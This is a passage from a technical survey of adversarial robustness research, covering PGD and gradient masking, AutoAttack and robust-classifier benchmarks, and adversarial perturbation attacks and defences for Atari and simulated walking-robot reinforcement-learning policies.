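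### One attack for all gradient attacks?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would reach a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, training against PGD would protect a network against all such attacks, which at the time included nearly every known attack.

For their main evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and recorded the final losses. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed box, but the final losses for each image fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. The loss surface seems to have many separate peaks of nearly the same height, so it matters little which one PGD reaches. Such peaks are also nearly tied, and the argument from Danskin's theorem fails when there are ties.

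The evidence is narrower than the conjecture because it covers few images and all the runs used the same algorithm and loss. A different kind of gradient attack could still do better. On MNIST, using 20 restarts lowered the network's accuracy under 40-step PGD from 93.2 to 90.4 percent. Madry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, higher peaks in the loss could exist, and they invited others to attack the networks they released.

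RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists the CIFAR-10 network from Madry et al. at 44.04 percent accuracy under much stronger attacks, close to the 45.8 percent in the 2017 paper. For many later defences, however, PGD tests greatly overstated robustness.

### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient points towards higher loss. Under gradient masking, the gradient is zero, random or misleading even though harmful perturbations exist. PGD then fails to find them, so the network looks robust.

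Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially, staying within the original papers' perturbation budgets. Their attacks reduced five of the seven to 5 percent accuracy or less. Mądry and colleagues' training method, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47 percent accuracy under attack.

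Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. In the first, which they call gradient shattering, the defence contains an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding pixel values. In the second, the defence changes the image or network at random on every run, so a gradient from one run is wrong for the next. In the third, the image passes through a long chain of computation before classification, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back.

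Masking can also happen by accident. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 5 points. The wrong label then has a probability of about 0.7 percent, and the gradient is usable. If the network multiplies all its scores by 30, every image keeps its label, but the lead grows to 150 and the wrong label's probability falls to about 10⁻⁶⁵. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. PGD works with tiny gradients because it uses only their signs, but a zero gradient has no sign, so the pixel doesn't change.

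Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry in the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant, which does not change the classifier's answers, made PGD far more effective.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

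- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each of these should be impossible if the gradient attack works properly. Mądry and colleagues had already pointed out a case like the third one in an earlier paper, which reported 70 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a 0 to 1 scale, based on tests with FGSM alone. No classifier could score that well against a working attack, because any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey.

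A network can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a counterexample, after researchers had begun to treat the list as proof that a defence was sound. Some of the checks now run automatically, including a comparison of white-box and black-box results in the testing tool *Auto-ART* (2026).

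### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence after studying how that defence works. Athalye and colleagues developed an attack method for each of the three causes of masking they identified.

If a defence cleans the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, the tester runs that operation normally on the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A cleaning step returns nearly the same image, so the approximation can be "output equals input". Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter less over many steps. Against a randomised defence, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation. For long chains of computation, the tester rewrites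 the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through the chain.

Adaptive attacks take skill, and the people testing a defence are often its inventors, who have little reason to want it broken. Croce and Hein found poor evaluations even in papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines. They wanted a test with no settings to choose, and built AutoAttack from four attacks:

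- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it withstands all four.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.

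The second loss, which Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids the scaling problem. It is the correct label's lead over the best wrong label, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with the sign reversed. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 30 doesn't change it.

They compared search methods and losses on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. The table gives average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The middle row gives results for a loss from Carlini and Wagner, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the correct label's score.

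| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Searching the same cross-entropy loss more thoroughly gained less than one point on average, as the restart experiment suggests, while changing the loss gained more than four. All of these attacks use only gradients, so PGD on cross-entropy does not represent every gradient-based attack. The conjecture describes the peaks of the cross-entropy loss more accurately than it describes robustness as a whole.

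Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percent.

How much PGD overestimates robustness depends on how a network was trained. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack scores 1.6 to 4.3 points below those for 100-step PGD on four PGD-trained ImageNet networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a gap of almost 9 points, from 51.31 to 42.43 percent, for a network trained with a low-compute variant of FGSM.

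Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum standard, and adaptive attacks still succeed more often than it does against some defences. MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to a trained network, scored 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lowered this to 73.10 percent after an attack using BPDA. The older score would have ranked it first, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still names it as the most robust model. A defence based on differential equations fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent when attackers added perturbations computed on the network it was built from. RobustBench does not accept defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each image, because a standard suite cannot test them carefully enough.

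Testers can't apply AutoAttack unchanged to a robot policy that outputs seven continuous numbers. Such a policy has no labels to rank or target, so the DLR loss is meaningless. Auto-PGD's step-size rule still applies, as do most of the warning signs.

### Robust classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The standard L-infinity tests use a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 labels. For ImageNet, they use 4/255. Ye and colleagues used the 8/255 budget on robots.

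| Benchmark | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Leader on RobustBench, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Leader on RobustBench, from 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L, in Reznik and colleagues | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack, whereas ordinary networks make almost no mistakes on unperturbed images. The Swin-L result comes from 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.5 points.

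Progress since 2024 has been slow. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) reached 72.03 percent on CIFAR-10, slightly below the leader, but with a higher clean accuracy of 95.13 percent. Their ImageNet network scored 56.42 percent. The training method is still close to that of 2017, but uses ten PGD steps of 2/255 instead of seven.

The main difference is the amount of training data. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, now supply millions of extra training images. In Huang, Chen and Lin's comparison, a network trained without them scored 55.27 percent on CIFAR-10. A similar network scored 63.35 percent with 1 million synthetic images and 67.31 percent with 20 million, though it also trained for longer. The RobustBench leader used 300 million. Huang, Chen and Lin added a method that makes the classifier's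 internal features resemble the diffusion model's, which raised their best CIFAR-10 result by 0.7 points.

Making a classifier robust still lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the robust models on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Many of the matches were approximate, and with exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap fell to 14.0 points.

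Training against one kind of perturbation also gives limited protection against others. Huang, Chen and Lin tested their best ImageNet network with an L2 budget of 2.0. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 6.1, roughly three times that budget. Yet accuracy was lower under the L2 attack, at 47.64 percent compared with 56.42 percent under the 4/255 attack, because the L2 attacker could concentrate the change on fewer pixels.

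Robust networks do not necessarily classify images as people do, either. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing, while the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85 percent of the time. The design partly explains the networks' poor score, since at least one of the two had to be wrong on every image. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images agreed with participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

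## From labels to actions: Huang et al. on game-playing policies

FGSM and PGD push a network away from a correct answer, such as the label on an image in a classification dataset. Frames from a video game have no such label. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a game, and Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that it is never told which action was right. Huang and colleagues found a substitute for the missing label and used FGSM against policies that play Atari games from the screen image.

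### The policy's own choice as the label

Most of these policies output a probability for each available action. Huang and colleagues assume that a well-trained policy usually chooses well, so they treat its most probable action, a*, as the correct label. The loss is the cross-entropy against that label:

L(o) = −log π(a* | o).

Suppose a policy playing Pong gives "up" a probability of 0.7, so the loss is 0.36. A perturbation that lowers this probability to 0.3 raises the loss to 1.20. Kurakin and colleagues make the same substitution when they advise attacking a classifier's predicted label instead of the true one.

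One of the three training algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN), produces no probabilities. Its network estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward expected after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. The policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its output, written as probabilities, is 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. A slight change to a pixel changes the Q-values slightly, but as long as the same action has the highest Q-value, the probabilities do not change and the loss stays at −log 1 = 0. The gradient is therefore zero, except in rare frames where two actions tie, and FGSM has no gradient signs from which to build a perturbation.

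Huang and colleagues get around this by converting the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/T), with the temperature T set to 1.

Q-values of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 become probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and the loss is 0.60. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇L = −0.45 ∇Q₁ + 0.33 ∇Q₂ + 0.12 ∇Q₃,

so the attack lowers the top Q-value and raises the others, the runner-up most of all. The softmax serves only to compute the perturbation. During play, the policy still takes the action with the highest Q-value. If one action led by 150, its probability would round to 1 and the gradient would vanish again, as it did for the classifier with inflated scores. A higher temperature would prevent that.

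An attack can raise the policy's loss without lowering its score. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, note that Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays put. If an attack switches the policy from one "up" action to the other, the loss rises but the paddle still moves up.

Some wrong actions are also much worse than others. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) object that making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely. Their attack instead raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value. It did more damage than Huang and colleagues' attack on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

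However, the attacks in that comparison differ in more than their loss. Pattanaik and colleagues' attack tried several step lengths and kept whichever led to the action with the lowest Q-value, while FGSM took one step without checking the result. Random noise with the same check also beat both FGSM and a version of their own attack that followed the gradient without checking, so the checking probably mattered more than the loss. The two test problems also have only four and two input values, so random search can cover the possibilities far better than it could with thousands of pixels.

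Both losses apply to a single decision. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer family of attacks that use reinforcement learning to choose perturbations that lower total future reward.

### Four games, three training algorithms

Huang and colleagues trained policies to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used DQN, TRPO and A3C. The TRPO and A3C policies draw each action at random from the probabilities they output. All the policies used the same small convolutional architecture. Its input was the last four frames, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 values between 0 and 1.

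For each game and algorithm, Huang et al. trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three whose scores came within 80 percent of the maximum. For some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one policy met this threshold. Each result is the average score over ten rollouts.

In many cases, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to L-infinity perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Lin and colleagues used a slower optimisation-based attack on five games and also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of them, but found the opposite in Pong. With at most three policies per combination of game and algorithm, such differences may come from individual training runs rather than the algorithms.

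Huang and colleagues also tested versions of FGSM for the L2 and L1 norms. The L2 version moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The L1 version takes pixels in order of gradient size, largest first, and changes each as far as the pixel range allows until the budget runs out. The table shows what the matched budgets allow when ε is 0.001, and how much the loss would rise if it were linear.

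| Norm | Budget | Largest change it allows | Rise in a linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.001 | Every value by 0.001 | 28.2 × the average gradient size |
| L2 | 0.168 | Spread in proportion to the gradient | 28.2 × the root-mean-square gradient |
| L1 | 28.2 | About 28 values from black to white | 28.2 × the average of the largest gradients |

The root mean square of a set of numbers is at least their average size and usually well below the largest few. The L1 attack should therefore do the most damage at the same ε, and Huang and colleagues found that it did. The linear argument is only a rough guide, because turning a pixel from black to white is a large change. In one Pong frame, the L1 attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. A person could see such a change but not the L-infinity one.

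A drop in score also doesn't show how the policy fails. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, give the example of a taxi policy. An attack may stop it from ever picking up the passenger, or let it pick up the passenger but never reach the destination. They argue that loss of reward is too coarse a measure for an attacker or tester who cares which of these happens.

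### A budget smaller than a pixel step

An 8-bit image stores pixel values as whole numbers. One step between values is about 0.0039 on a 0 to 1 scale, so a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step. If the attack raises a pixel from 100 to about 100.26, saving the image in 8 bits rounds it back to 100. Rounding undoes the change to every pixel that started as a whole number whenever the budget is below half a step, or about 0.002.

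Huang and colleagues point out that their perturbations are so small that the perturbed inputs become indistinguishable from the originals when converted to 8-bit images. This also means that the conversion removes the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier argued that a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than one step of the 8-bit scale, because an 8-bit image discards them.

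Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, worked out how rounding affects FGSM in general. It cancels the attack when the budget is below half a step and strengthens it when the budget is between half a step and a full one. For example, a budget of 0.003 rounds up to a full step of 0.0039, so a tester who saves the images before running the policy would exceed the stated budget by about 30 percent. Rounding matters less at larger budgets. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that it rarely affects FGSM's success at a budget of 0.1.

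An 8-bit camera feed, saved file or video link can't carry a perturbation of 0.001, so an attacker with that budget has to alter the numbers after the system last stores them in 8 bits, usually inside the program that runs the policy. Bonnet and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the network can feed any numbers to a private copy, but has to deliver a real image to the original. They add that checking whether the input values lie on 8-bit steps would block most published attacks.

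An attacker might get round this by changing colour values on the screen. An Atari screen has 210 by 160 colour pixels, so each value the policy reads combines several of them. If the software averages neighbouring pixels and keeps the fractions, changing one colour value on the screen by a full step changes the policy's input by only a fraction of a step. Huang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

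The four-frame input creates another difficulty because FGSM changes all four frames, but three of them are already in the policy's memory when the newest arrives. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, object that the attack therefore needs write access to that memory. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that an attacker with such access could simply overwrite the memory and would not need a subtle perturbation. Speed is less of an obstacle, since on their hardware FGSM took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds per input in Pong, well within the roughly 16 milliseconds available between frames.

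Policies also fail under perturbations that avoid both problems. Tekgul and colleagues attacked policies trained with three algorithms on three Atari games. In one attack, they computed a perturbation in advance and added it to each frame as it arrived, so the attack needed no access to the memory. At budgets of 0.004 (just over one 8-bit step) and above, it cut the score by more than half in all nine combinations of algorithm and game. At 0.01, FGSM destroyed performance completely in eight of the nine. The weakness Huang and colleagues found is real, but their most striking budget applies only to an attacker who is already inside the system.

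### Transfer between policies

The same perturbation often fools different classifiers trained on the same data. One might expect policies to differ more, because each one gathers its own training data by playing. Different starting weights lead to different moves, which lead to different frames, so two policies trained for the same game could learn to rely on different features of the screen.

Huang and colleagues tested this with two attackers who lacked the target's weights. Both could train their own policies on the same game:

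- In transfer across policies, the attacker knew the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, but not the random starting weights. The attacker computed perturbations on another policy trained in the same way.
- In transfer across algorithms, the attacker did not know the algorithm or its settings either, and used a policy trained with a different one.

The attacks became weaker as the attacker knew less about the target policy. White-box perturbations did the most damage, followed by those computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm, then those computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm. In most games, though, even this last group lowered the score significantly, especially at larger perturbation budgets.

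L1 perturbations were an exception, working almost as well across algorithms as with full access for most combinations of game and algorithm. A likely reason is that a few bright pixels can form an object such as the fake ball, which any policy that tracks the ball may react to. The effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen probably depends more on one network's weights.

All the policies had the same architecture and input processing, so these results probably overstate how well a perturbation would transfer to an unfamiliar system. The attacker also needed access to the game to train a substitute policy. He et al. (2026) still assume such access in their black-box tests.

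*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Korkmaz, who found that even Atari policies trained for robustness remained vulnerable to perturbations in directions that do not depend on the policy.

### Random noise and chosen frames

Huang and colleagues did not compare FGSM with random noise, but Kos and Song did in an independent study at about the same time. They trained an A3C policy on Pong with frames of 42 by 42 pixels and perturbed every frame. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, but noise of up to 0.05 severely damaged play. FGSM succeeded at far lower levels, and Kos and Song used a budget of 0.001 in later tests.

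That gap roughly matches the linear argument, by which an aligned perturbation of 1,764 pixels should have about √1,764 = 42 times the effect of one with random signs. The match is only approximate because Kos and Song tried few noise levels and drew their noise from 0 upwards, which also brightened the whole picture. Even so, the Pong policy tolerated noise far better than Li and colleagues' world-action model did.

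Kos and Song then retrained the policy on noisy or FGSM-perturbed frames. The retrained policy was more resistant to FGSM, even at budgets not used in retraining. But they tested only FGSM, and such a test can be misleading, as it was for the CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM images. They also mapped which action the policy chose under small changes to a single frame, and the map looked even more fragmented after retraining.

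Someone attacking a policy, unlike someone attacking a classifier, can also choose when to perturb the input. Perturbing every frame takes more effort and gives a defender more chances to notice. Kos and Song compared several attack schedules in Pong, with perturbations bounded by 0.001.

| Schedule | Frames perturbed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbation for every frame | All | Very effective |
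| Every tenth frame, none in between | About 125 per game | Not very effective |
| New perturbation every tenth frame, reused in between | All | As effective as a new one every time |
| Only when the policy expects a high reward | About 120 per game | Very effective |

Reuse works because a perturbation computed for one frame still fools the policy on the next nine, so an attacker can skip nine-tenths of the gradient computations without weakening the attack. The last schedule depends on the value function, A3C's running estimate of future reward. Kos and Song perturbed a frame only when this estimate exceeded 1.4, which happens when the policy is close to winning a point. This schedule did far more damage than the every-tenth schedule while perturbing almost the same number of frames.

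To target frames where the choice of action mattered most, Lin and colleagues attacked only when the probability of the policy's most likely action exceeded that of its least likely action by more than a threshold. For DQN, they turned Q-values into probabilities with the same softmax as Huang and colleagues. In Pong, the difference is small while the ball is far from the paddle and large just before the ball arrives. A perturbation when the difference was small had no effect on the reward, but one when it was large made the policy move the paddle down instead of up and miss the ball.

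Across five games, attacking about 25 percent of the time steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. Each pixel could change by at most 0.007, nearly two 8-bit steps, and each perturbation pushed the policy towards its lowest-ranked action. Both timing methods use the policy's outputs on the clean frame to decide whether to change it, so the attacker needs access to the policy or a good copy of it.

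## Simulated walking robots: Zhang et al. on perturbed state readings

A policy for a walking robot usually takes a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and outputs a continuous command for each motor, whereas an Atari policy takes thousands of pixels and outputs one of a few button presses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out the form of the worst bounded attack on such a robot policy over a whole rollout. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a second neural network to carry out that attack.

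Both papers used robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A policy earns reward mainly by moving the robot forward, and a good one earns several thousand points per rollout.

| Robot | Readings | Motor commands | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 3 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | 6 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, long body) | 17 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | 8 | 0.15 |

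The 2020 experiments also included a humanoid with 376 readings and a budget of 0.075. The budgets apply to normalised readings. Normalisation usually gives each reading a standard deviation of 1, in which case a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker shift a reading by up to a twentieth of its typical variation. Later papers, including *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025), used the same budgets.

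### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s and the policy π takes an action a. The environment then gives a reward r and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ, such as 0.99.

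Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds to a Markov decision process a set B(s) of false states that an adversary may report when the true state is s. In their experiments, B(s) contains every reading within ε of the true one. The policy chooses its action based on the false state, but the environment computes the reward and the next state from the true one.

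If the policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary decision process viewed from the other side. The adversary's "action" is the state it reports, its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed, and the policy is just part of the environment. Standard theory then guarantees that a worst adversary exists, that it doesn't need to randomise, and that the same adversary is worst from every starting state. The policy's value under this adversary satisfies

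V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ r + γV(s′) ],

where the policy draws its action after seeing ŝ, and r and s′ follow from that action in the true state s. When the states are few enough to list, a tester can start from any guess for V and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

### When no policy is best

In an ordinary decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist under attack, using an example with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The policy earns one point whenever it moves out of state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3. The adversary can report any state as any other, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

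| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The ideal policy loses all its reward because the adversary can always report a state that triggers the wrong action. A policy that picks actions at random ignores the readings, so false ones can't hurt it. No deterministic policy does at least as well as random choice from all three states.

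No policy is best from all three states. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, which requires never moving there. But if it ever moves when the reported state is 1, the adversary can report state 1 while the robot is in state 2. The policy must therefore always stay, which earns nothing from state 1, where choosing at random earns 50. A designer who knows where the robot will start can still look for the best policy from that state.

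The proof covers only policies that react to the current reading, and it depends on an adversary strong enough to make the policy confuse states that need different actions. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* describes a later result for weaker adversaries. If no allowed perturbation changes which action is best, the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack in every state.

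### Attacks on one step at a time

Zhang and colleagues compared several attacks that choose each perturbation separately. The critic attack, which Pattanaik and colleagues introduced, uses a critic, a network that estimates the Q-value Q(s, a) of action a in state s. It searches for the false state ŝ that minimises

Q(s, π(ŝ)).

The original version computed the gradient as if the false state were also the true one. Zhang and colleagues held the true state fixed, which made the attack more successful. They trained most of their walking policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose critic rates states but not actions. For these policies, the critic attack can only search for a false state with a low rating. The policy then chooses an action suited to a robot in trouble, but that action may do little harm in the robot's real state.

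The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. It maximises the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the policy's action distributions on the true and false readings. A PPO policy draws each motor command from a bell curve, and for one command the divergence is

½ ((μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) / σ)²,

where μ is the average command and σ its standard deviation. If a false reading moves the average by 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the divergence is 2. The gradient is zero at the true reading, where the difference is smallest, so an attack that starts there can't move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gradient steps.

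For the robust Sarsa (RS) attack, the tester runs the finished policy, trains a new critic on the results, and uses it in the critic attack. The critic's training loss penalizes large changes in Q when the action changes slightly, because a critic whose Q values vary sharply where the true values don't gives misleading gradients. On Hopper, the attack cut the reward to 779 with this penalty but only to 2,757 without it. On the humanoid, however, the attack was stronger without the penalty.

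### Why the worst step can miss the worst rollout

A robot has to walk straight ahead for two steps, and it loses one point for every metre it moves sideways. False readings can shift each step by up to 0.3 metres to the left or 0.2 metres to the right. There is a drop 0.3 metres to the right of the path, and the robot loses 10 points if it falls.

| First step | Loss on first step | Largest possible loss on second step | Total |
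|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m left | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 m right | 0.2 | 10.2 | 10.4 |

An attack that maximises the immediate deviation sends the robot left, and then no allowed perturbation can make it fall on the second step. Running PGD for longer or from more starting points wouldn't help, because moving left already gives the largest immediate deviation.

A perfect ordinary critic would also favour left, because its Q-values assume that the policy receives true readings from the next step on, and an undisturbed robot 0.2 metres to the right would walk straight ahead. The equation for the worst adversary gives the correct answer because its V(s′) includes the damage from later perturbations.

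Zhang and colleagues approximated that worst adversary by training a network with PPO. The network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation, clipped to the budget, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. This needs no gradients from the policy, but the attacker must run the policy many times and observe the true state and reward. For each policy, they trained between 100 and 200 adversaries with different settings and reported the most damaging one. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the attack, since a trained network may miss the true worst case.

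### How ordinary policies did

Each figure is an average over 50 rollouts. The learned adversary appears only in the 2021 paper.

| PPO policy | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2020 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | – |
| Walker2d, 2020 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | – |
| Humanoid, 2020 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | – |
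| Hopper, 2021 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d, 2021 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant, 2021 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, 2021 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

In Zhang et al.'s 2020 experiments, random noise, the critic attack and MAD each reduced the Walker2d policy's reward by about 3 percent or less, while RS reduced it by 80 percent. Testing with only the first three attacks would have made this policy look robust. In the 2021 experiments, the learned adversary was the strongest attack on all four robots. Ant and HalfCheetah almost stopped moving under RS, but the learned adversary made them run backwards, which is why their rewards are negative.

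The closed loop is a more likely explanation for this damage than the linear argument from image classifiers, because an attacker can push the robot the same way for hundreds of steps, while random errors partly cancel. The linear argument explains little here because the √d advantage over random noise is only about 3.3 for Hopper's 11 readings.

Results also vary a lot between training runs. Random noise reduced the Walker2d policy's reward by 3 percent in the 2020 paper and by 33 percent in the 2021 paper, with the same algorithm and budget. For the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each method and reported the one with median robustness.

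### A penalty for reacting to small changes

The simplest form of adversarial training failed on these robots. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies while the critic attack perturbed half or all of the steps. The resulting Hopper policies scored 174 and 6 respectively without any attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training. A classifier in adversarial training is still given the correct label for every image, but a walking policy has to discover good actions itself and may never find any if it falls over at once.

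Zhang and colleagues instead let the policy practise on true readings and added a penalty to its training loss. The idea comes from a bound they proved on how much value an attack can take away:

largest loss of value ≤ α × D.

D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions on a true and a false reading. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. The constant α is 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest possible reward in one step. A policy whose actions barely change under perturbation can therefore lose only a little reward.

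However, the bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1 in size, α is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than 200 points of value, so the bound is only useful if D is below about 0.01. It gives a reason for using the penalty but guarantees almost nothing about a real walking policy.

For PPO the penalty is the quantity that the MAD attack maximises, added up over the visited states and multiplied by a weight κ:

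κ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ½ ((μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) / σ)².

Zhang and colleagues approximated the inner maximum in two ways. The first searches with noisy gradient steps and may miss the true maximum. The second, a convex relaxation, replaces each curved unit in the network with simpler limits to calculate a value that the maximum can't exceed. They called the resulting method SA-PPO.

For a policy with a few discrete actions, the relaxation can also prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the chosen action. A DQN policy for Pong trained this way kept its perfect score of 21 at a budget of 1/255, and every frame of its test games had such a proof. An ordinary policy fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible score. With continuous actions, the relaxation bounds how far the command can move but not how much reward the robot loses, which depends on the physics. *Certifying Lower Bounds for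 Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reviews newer methods that give guarantees on performance itself.

### Training against a learned adversary

A policy can react smoothly and still have a bad plan. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer but wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is better in fog, so a traveller who can't trust what they see should change their route as well as the way they walk.

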